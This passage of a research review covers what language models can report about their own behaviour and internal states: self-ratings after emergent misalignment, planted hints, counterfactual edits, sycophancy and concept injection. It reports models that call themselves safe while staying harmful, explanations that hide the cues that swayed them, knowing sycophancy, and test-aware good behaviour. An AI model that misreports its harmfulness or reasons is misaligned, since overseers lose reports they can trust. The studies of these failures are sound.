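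A model's self-description can also change as training adds a trait and then removes it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful on subjects far removed from the training examples, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the models again on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

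The self-ratings were least reliable after the repair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the measured score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Still, the self-ratings improved much more than the behavior did, mainly because the two smaller models remained harmful while describing themselves as safe. A developer who tested the repair by asking these models would have overestimated how well it worked.

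Models find it harder to report a trait that appears only in rare circumstances. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' ability to describe their own behavior was severely limited when a narrow trigger, such as an unusual string in the prompt, controlled that behavior.

A model can fail to report even a habit that doesn't depend on a trigger. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes. The share of dishes with none of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked what it avoided, the model named an average of 0.16 of the five ingredients, down from 0.48 before training. A version trained with rewards instead of imitation named 0.07 on average.

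Agarwal also reports that the model's answers about which ingredients it would use in a particular dish predicted its choices with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. But in that test the model left out garlic only 19% of the time, which doesn't fit a model that omits all five ingredients from 90% of dishes. Listing the ingredients for a dish is also so close to writing the recipe that a correct list may be a second sample of the behavior rather than evidence that the model knows how it behaves.

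The successes that Betley and colleagues report are compatible with the failures that Blandfort and Pawar found, because the tasks differ. A model fine-tuned to gamble has to report, often by choosing between two words, one trait that training has pushed far from normal. In the sycophancy test, a model has to rank 23 subjects by a habit that nobody deliberately gave it. A correct answer about gambling also doesn't show privileged access, since anyone who read the fine-tuning examples could give it.

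### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between the preferences people state and those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models. A model's stated preference is a principle it endorses when asked a general question, and its revealed preference is the pattern in its decisions in concrete situations.

Models' stated preferences can closely match their behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which they preferred in every pairing of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models advised a user where to donate. The rankings from the two tasks correlated between 0.94 and 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about the recipients they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

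Advice about donations closely resembles the original question, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. The link was weaker when Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, with one rising from 88.9% to 89.5%. A third showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear effect.

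Preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks that required tools, but the test used only ten recipients and five runs per task, so it could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the donation.

The measured agreement also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that letting models express no preference in the general questions raised agreement between their answers and their later choices, because it removed weak preferences. Allowing neutral answers in the concrete situations lowered agreement to zero or below for many models, because they kept choosing "depends" or "equal".

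Some mismatches make models look better than they behave, as with the forecasts of harmful behavior. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when they answered questionnaires than when they played strategic games.

Even a close match between a model's stated preferences and its choices may be weak evidence about that individual model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, and found that all had similar preferences. If models share preferences, one model's stated preferences will also predict another's choices. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies of stated preferences, including the one by Slama and colleagues, lack a baseline that predicts behavior without consulting the model.

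Slama and colleagues also looked at the reasons models gave for refusing to answer the reading questions. When the money would go to a recipient it liked less, one model more often objected that it would be helping someone cheat. The questions came from the same set and only the recipient changed, so the objection to cheating could not fully explain the refusals.

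## Whether models know what would change their answers

Slama and colleagues cast doubt on a model's stated reason by changing only the recipient of the money and counting how often the model gave that reason. The same method can test any diagnosis that attributes a failure to something in the prompt. If a model says that parameter names led it to misread a function, other names should have led to a different answer. Claims that a particular edit to the input would change the model's behavior are counterfactual, and anyone who can run the model can check them.

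Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for a story about two television shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first in the list, and when the experimenters moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Like the passers-by who chose stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study, the model gave a sensible reason for its choice but did not mention position.

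A written explanation usually implies many counterfactual claims. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related inputs. In their example, GPT-4 says it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say the same about pork belly, but it answers that pork belly is not hard to find there.

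To score a model's explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions, and a reader worked out what answer the explanation implied for each. Precision is the share of questions on which the model gave the implied answer, excluding questions for which the explanation implied none. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, where guessing would score about 50%. When the researchers forced a model to defend an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations.

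People could not tell how precise an explanation was by reading it. Their ratings of its plausibility had a correlation of only about 0.01 to 0.02 with its precision. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make them more accurate.

### Planted hints

Experimenters can know the cause of an answer in advance by planting it. In the hint setting, they add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and then remove it. If the answer changes, the cue mattered, and a truthful explanation should mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 checked whether models' reasoning mentioned a biased hint that had changed their answers.

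A fair test also needs cases where the cue made no difference; otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always citing the cue. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) included both kinds in *Did the Model Use That?*. They gave eleven frontier models factual questions with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four attempts without it. It counted as not influential if the model rejected it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four attempts without it.

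Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. The other two credited suggestions more freely, including ones that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues combined the two kinds of error in one score:

balanced accuracy = (influential suggestions credited + other suggestions not credited) ÷ 2

GPT-5.5 credited 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others, so its balanced accuracy was (55 + 77) ÷ 2, or 66%. No other model did better, and guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 53%. A stricter instruction stating the counterfactual criterion did not help the open models tested, but training directly on measured labels raised four of them to 85–90%.

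These omissions matter to someone who uses a model for a second opinion. The model's agreement is some evidence that the user is right only if it would have given the same answer without the user's suggestion, and the user usually can't tell from the reply whether it would have.

Similar gaps appear in decisions about whether to deploy a system. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), changing how a report was framed reversed half to four-fifths of the selected decisions, but the models acknowledged the framing in only 20–68% of cases. They also stressed factors that had little influence. A changed framing is harder to point to than a changed number, which may partly explain why the models often didn't mention it.

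Results from planted hints may not carry over to other causes. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) improved the score for explanations by 35 points on planted hints but by only 2 points on a broader set of related questions. A planted hint is a single, conspicuous cause, and a model can learn to look for it.

### Asking the model for the edit

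A user can also ask the model to supply the edit, with a question such as "What would have to be different for you to decide the other way?" The reply is a self-generated counterfactual. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on three prediction tasks:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education;
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors;
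- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the experimenters could record a model's answer to every one and find the smallest change to any input that would flip the model's answer.

An edit is valid if the model changes its answer when it sees the edited input in a new conversation. Excess distance measures how much further a valid edit goes than it had to:

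excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest input that flips the answer

The distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results, so opposite extremes of the data are a distance of 1 apart. Ages in the income task run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years. Suppose changing a person's age by 8 years would flip the prediction, but the model proposes a change of 40 years and leaves education unchanged. The excess distance is (40 − 8) ÷ 79 ÷ 2, or about 0.20.

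When asked for any change that would flip their answers, the models nearly always found one. On the income task, 97% of their edits were valid on average. But the edits were larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 produced valid edits every time on all three tasks, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed, 46% of the time, the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an edit changes the answer but doesn't show which feature the decision depended on.

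When asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, the models often made edits that were too small. On the income task, the average share of edits that worked fell to 36%. The edits that worked were close to minimal, but mostly because the original input was already near the point where the answer changes. Across all tasks and models, only 15% of replies found a smallest possible change, up from 3% without the instruction. A doctor who asked what would move a patient into the low-risk group could therefore get a target that leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

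Mayne and colleagues ruled out random variation as an explanation, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income task also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also ruled out poor arithmetic for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four inputs at least 98% of the time in a separate test. They then read 30 chains of thought from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The model calculated distances correctly but wrote about the decision as if another model had made it, and it never tried to predict its own answer. Instructing it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

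Larger models do better when the input is ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to change movie reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to flip their own classifications. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This may reflect a better grasp of language more than self-knowledge. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" should flip almost any model's classification of a review, whereas the age at which a model starts predicting a high income differs from model to model.

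Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models first identify the parts of the text behind their answer and then edit those parts. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, which made the explanations look better. But the edits flipped the models' answers less often, so the explanations were less accurate.

### When explanations help a reader predict

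A reader can often predict a model's answer without any explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, given only a description of the task and the category names. On several datasets the language models predicted correctly more than 70% of the time, even on a sample in which the classifiers were wrong half the time. The explanation may therefore contribute little to a high precision score such as GPT-4's.

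Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, addressed this by having readers predict each answer twice, with and without the explanation. They report the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader's accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, which is a normalized gain of 30%. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the reader.

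The study tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from real records about health, income, employment and marketing, and the rest were moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. A model decided the first case and explained its decision, and five other language models predicted what it would decide in the second. The explanations improved these predictions for every model, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%.

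To find out how much of this depended on a model's privileged access to its own reasons, the experimenters replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family (a line of related models, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5) that had reached the same decision. In all five families, normalized gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the original explanations. For the Claude models, it was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the substitutes. An outside model's explanation thus provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, but the remaining difference was consistent across families and too large to be due to chance.

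A model can have this advantage without observing its own decision process. A model that treats chest pain as a strong sign of heart disease will probably use that belief both when it decides and when it explains its decision, while another model might reach the same decision from the patient's age. The first model's explanation would then help a reader more, because it comes from beliefs that will also shape that model's next decision.

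Some explanations misled readers: for the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight, killing four men, when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. Despite this principle, it swerved into the men when the sexes were swapped. Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, with a normalized gain of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

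This is the best evidence that models' ordinary explanations are informative about their behavior. But it comes from decisions with two possible outcomes and a short list of features, where a model had no obvious reason to misreport its criteria. These conditions rarely hold when a user asks a model to explain a strange reply.

### Causes found in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE to study behavior whose causes nobody had planted. It works in four steps:

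1. Sample. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that another model will use to detect the behavior in every later response.
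3. Investigate. The investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behavior occurs. It does this 5 to 15 times to separate the likely cause from its rivals.
4. Verify. A judge model reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the explanation.

The behaviors varied. In one case, a target model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead. An investigation with full measurements cost about $2 in model usage.

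The experiments also supply test questions with known answers. Each question presents a counterfactual claim that a certain edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues labeled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed the rate by 15 points or less. They excluded claims in between because chance variation across 30 responses could put them on the wrong side of the 30-point threshold. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

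They first used the claims to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of labeled features. An outside model judged whether each claim about Gemma-3-27B was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five uses of one tool.

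The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that the outside model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
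| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. Neither more tool calls nor a second target model changed the result for Opus. The outside models did use the tools' output. With Opus, each tool reversed roughly a tenth of the answers, introducing about as many mistakes as it corrected.

In one case from an earlier run, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Opus noticed this in the transcript and leaned toward the right answer, that changing the default would change the behavior. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus switched to the wrong answer.

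The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior but not the causal link between them. For claims where the edit changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output included that link only 0.6% of the time. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those habits tend to show up in activations as content that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the causes in CHIVE are already in the prompt.

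The result applies to tools that only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the outside model change activations or prompts, because that would be running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. They presented each claim as a follow-up question to the model's own transcript and trained the model to answer yes or no. Opus had investigated the small model, so training may have merely passed on a stronger model's judgment. To avoid this problem, they had the large model investigate itself.

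Both models improved on behaviors left out of training, including those in conversations generated by an automated safety-testing tool. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8, which saw the same transcripts and had no special training. On the full set of claims, before the experimenters removed those with vague causes, the trained models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus.

The training also improved the models' answers about hints, which it had not targeted. One test used forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, each followed by the user's opinion. The model had to state whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, the small model always answered yes. Afterward, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. It did less well on exam questions,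 answering yes in 53% of the cases where the hint had made no difference. The large model had the opposite problem, recognizing only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict.

None of this required privileged access, since another model trained on the same claims did just as well. The comparison used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same pair for which Li, Guo and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction in the hint setting. The measured record of behavior seems to explain what the models learned from CHIVE, and a developer could give that record to any capable model.

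Karvonen and colleagues also tried to keep Qwen3-8B's behavior from changing while they fine-tuned it to describe that behavior. They added a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities in ordinary conversations. The penalty kept the behavior nearly constant but did not make the model's predictions more accurate.

A user who asks for a diagnosis wants the model to come up with a possible cause, which a yes-or-no question already supplies. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained both models to write full explanations that listed the causes and the supporting experiments. They then asked five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, to predict the effects of edits, both with and without these explanations.

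Explanations from the untrained models didn't improve readers' predictions. Training taught the models to write in the confident style of an investigation report, naming specific edits and their effects, but they were often wrong. The trained models' explanations still helped the weakest readers, but the strongest could already predict well from the transcript and lost accuracy when they relied on the explanations.

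The lack of benefit from untrained explanations seems to contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference. A model explaining a heart disease prediction can choose from a few listed features, while a mistake in a long conversation can have a cause that neither the user nor the model would propose.

### Asking a copy instead of imagining

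A model doesn't have to predict how it would answer a changed prompt if it can run that prompt and see. Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1. They adapted 65 scenarios from an earlier dataset about decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also asked each question with that information removed to see how the model decided without it.

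The experimenters measured decisions in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Including race and gender moved GPT-4.1's decisions by an average of 3.85, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. When the experimenters asked it to decide as it would have if it hadn't known the person's race and gender, its decisions moved even further from those it made without that information. The average distance rose to 9.24, a factor of about 10,000 in the odds. Qwen's distance grew from 1.34 to 5.46. Some average differences between groups shrank, so a developer who checked only those differences could have concluded that the instruction worked.

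Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. Their redactions were often incomplete, since many left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. The experimenters therefore supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy. Both models usually adopted it. Their decisions came closer to the blind ones than under any other method, and statistically significant differences between groups disappeared.

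The method worked less well against sycophancy. In 60 disputes between two people, the models read both sides' full accounts, and the experimenters varied only which side belonged to the user. Identifying a side as the user's raised GPT-4.1's log-odds of supporting it by an average of 9.34. Telling the model not to be sycophantic overcorrected, and the same label then lowered the log-odds by 5.94. When shown a blinded copy's verdict, GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favored the user and 76% of those that did not. Qwen accepted 94% and 89%, respectively.

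Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because the models could see an unbiased answer and overruled it. The difference in acceptance rates shows that the user's identity still affected the final answer, but this could have happened without anything like intent. A developer can avoid the problem by using the copy's verdict directly instead of returning it to a model that knows which side the user is on.

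Running a copy of the model on an edited prompt can test only causes that someone can remove from the text. An auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, even though it never said so. Karvonen and colleagues give this as an example of a question that has no clean prompt edit to test it.

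## What models can report about their internal states

A model can easily say that it suspected a test, but the transcript can't confirm this because the suspicion would be in the model's activations. Experimenters who planted hints in prompts solved a similar problem by choosing the cause themselves. Concept injection uses the same approach inside the model. An experimenter adds the activation pattern for a known concept, then asks the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what.

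### How concept injection works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its results to the list before the next layer uses it. Concepts correspond roughly to patterns of higher and lower numbers in the list.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised the test in 2025. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for the same prompt with other words removes whatever all such requests have in common. The difference is the concept vector, and the injection is an addition:

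new activations = original activations + strength × concept vector

Here is an invented example with three numbers instead of thousands. If a layer's activations are (5, 1, 2) for "bread" and average (2, 1, 3) for other words, the concept vector is the difference, (3, 0, −1). Injecting it at strength 2 adds (6, 0, −2) to that layer's activations.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so the model could not use it to tell whether one had occurred. But the model could infer an injected thought from its own reply, for example if it had started writing about bread. Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently.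 Another model graded the replies.

### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and the others did worse. Without an injection, none of the nine reported a thought in 100 trials.

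A successful report is therefore good evidence of an injection, but the absence of a report is only weak evidence against one. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, Opus 4.1 would correctly report 20 injections. Of the other 180 trials, 80 would contain an injection, so the absence of a report would lower the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

After a weak injection of a concept, the model usually denied that anything had happened. After a very strong one, it often wrote about the concept without answering the question, or produced garbled text. In one case, when the injected concept was "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

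Tests gave evidence against two simpler explanations. One is that the injection made the model more inclined to answer yes to anything, but the same vectors did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions. The other is that the model reported a thought just to have a reason to mention the concept. When Lindsey told it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

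The explanation in the prompt mattered much more. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but the model appeared to recognize the concept in just 2 of 50 replies. Asking a model why it made a mistake is closer to this situation, since the user can't tell it what kind of internal state to look for.

Lindsey judges self-reports by four criteria, each of which excludes a different kind of false success.

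| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the internal state is true. | A model claims to know something that it doesn't know. |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed. | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because training taught it to. |
| Internality | The state affects the description without passing through the model's written output. | A model infers from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it. |
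| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as its own state before putting it into words. | An injection pushes the model to write "love" after it has already begun "I am thinking about". |

The injection experiments test the first three criteria directly, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. Saying that it detects a thought requires more of a model than repeating the injected word, so the model seems to register that something is out of place. Replies that correctly identified the injected concept also included details that no experiment verified, such as how intense or unnatural the thought felt. Lindsey considers these details possible confabulations.

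### Recognizing words that the model did not choose

A second experiment comes closer to asking a model about a mistake. Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply, a practice called prefilling, and the model continues as if it had written those words. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident.

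Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the original sentence. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own answer more often. Injecting a different word's vector did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer. The timing suggests that the model compared the word with activations from before the answer, instead of only rereading the text and judging whether the word was likely.

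This is some evidence of privileged access to a past internal state, since a reader of the transcript would see the same text either way. In this experiment, the activations affected whether Opus 4.1 said it had meant the planted word. But when it accepted the word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, and a user asking for a diagnosis usually wants to know the real reason.

The layer that worked best was just over halfway through the model, earlier than in the first experiment. Lindsey concludes that several narrow mechanisms probably support these abilities, so success on one kind of question gives little reason to expect success on another.

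### Detection without identification

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject vectors into Claude, so they have repeated the test on open models, with mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came earlier in the reply than correct ones. Detecting an injection took fewer tokens than naming the right concept. The models apparently detected the injection first, then often guessed the concept.

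If this pattern also holds for ordinary failures, it limits what developers can learn by asking models about them. A model might correctly report that something went wrong but confidently give the wrong cause, and the developer could not tell which part to trust.

Models may also hold information about an injection that they don't report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts while a Qwen model with 32 billion weights read the earlier part of a conversation. The model denied the injection in its replies, but its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false positives increased by 0.6%.

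The extra information also helped identify which of nine concepts Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had injected. The recovered concept carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected one, up from 0.62. That is about a third of the 3.2 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly.

Other attempts failed. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no effect in one of the largest open models, and suggests that Anthropic's training of its assistant may explain the difference. Lindsey's results support some role for training. Versions of Claude trained only to predict text never did better than their false alarm rate. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests had high false alarm rates too.

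### Whether the reports are about internal states

Lindsey's trials included only normal processing and injections, so a model that detects anything unusual gives the same answers as one that detects changes to its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two by adding an unusual condition with no injection. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

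Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could only report an injection or no injection. Llama detected injections considerably more often than Claude had. But both models also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. This alone is weak evidence against their ability to detect injections, because neither answer they could give described an altered prompt.

Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama's accuracy was near chance, and it chose the injection option too often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test doesn't establish awareness of internal changes, since sensitivity to anything odd would be enough to pass it.

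They do not conclude that the models lack introspection because, they note, a system could monitor its own states without knowing whether a state came from the prompt or from an injection, much as a person can notice a tune in their head without knowing where it came from. They could not test Claude. Lindsey found that Claude models could name an injected word and still copy out the sentence they were reading, which shows that the injection did not simply replace the text. But Lindsey asked about the "thought" and the text in separate questions, so the models never had to decide which one someone had altered.

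Singh and colleagues raise a different objection to experiments in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own activations. In one such experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues give the model a prompt that contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. They use the activations to measure how strongly the model holds each belief, sort the strengths into three levels, and ask the model to predict the level after showing it labeled examples.

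Llama 3 70B predicted the level correctly 46% of the time for the true belief and 54% for the false one. A simple classifier that saw only the model's fixed numerical codes for words such as "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. Gemma-3-27B scored 48% and 42%, compared with the classifier's 57% and 50%. The labels came from activations, but someone could predict them about as well from the input alone, perhaps because models know more about frequently mentioned places.

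Ji-An and colleagues ran another label experiment, in which models could predict labels that depended on a pattern in their activations related to whether an action was ethical. When Singh and colleagues replaced this pattern with an arbitrary one, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. The models had probably learned to judge the sentences rather than read their own activations.

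This objection applies to the temperature test that Comșa and Shanahan proposed, where the model's own sentence provides a clue, but not to concept injection, where the text provides none. Song and colleagues varied the style and subject of that sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2. Models nearly always reported a low temperature after writing a "factual" sentence, and three of the four reported a high one more often when writing about unicorns or other fictional creatures than about elephants. The models were inferring the temperature from the writing, as they did with "crazy" sentences.

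Temperature is a particularly hard test of introspection, though. The software applies it after the model has calculated its word probabilities, so the setting affects later activations only through the words it helped choose. A model with good access to its activations could therefore still fail the test.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the injection experiments on a wide range of models in December 2026 and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. A model may deny an injected thought because it has learned that AI systems don't have mental states, so a denial doesn't show that it failed to detect the injection. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The results generally weaken the case for introspection but don't settle the question. Only the companies that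 built the most promising models can run such tests on them, and Shiller argues that researchers there should now have to show that their models really differ from open ones.

A more convincing test would combine five controls: a sham injection, a random change of equal impact, an observer who sees only the visible output, a model trained to succeed, and a direct reading of the same activations. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found no earlier design that included all five. The last two controls would help distinguish a model that has no information about its state from one that has the information but doesn't report it.

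### The components that produce the reports

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) partly answered these objections by tracing how an injection leads to a report. The experiment showed a model ten labeled words and either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not learn anything from its own reply, and grading required no model.

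They then looked for the attention heads responsible for the answers. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. To find out what a head contributed, they ran the same prompt with and without an injection and copied the head's output from one run into the other.

In each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported a change at all. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads. Copying their outputs from an injected run into an untouched run made the model report a change more often, and copying in the other direction suppressed reports. One or two router heads in a later layer influenced which position the model named.

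In another test, the experimenters copied the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. When the models named a position, it was usually the injection position used for the router heads. The percentages below are averages over six ways of labeling the words.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the correct position after an injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
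| Answered "none" without an injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |
| Mixed outputs: named the router's position | 38% | 38% | 40% |
| Mixed outputs: named the gate's position | 3% | 3% | 5% |

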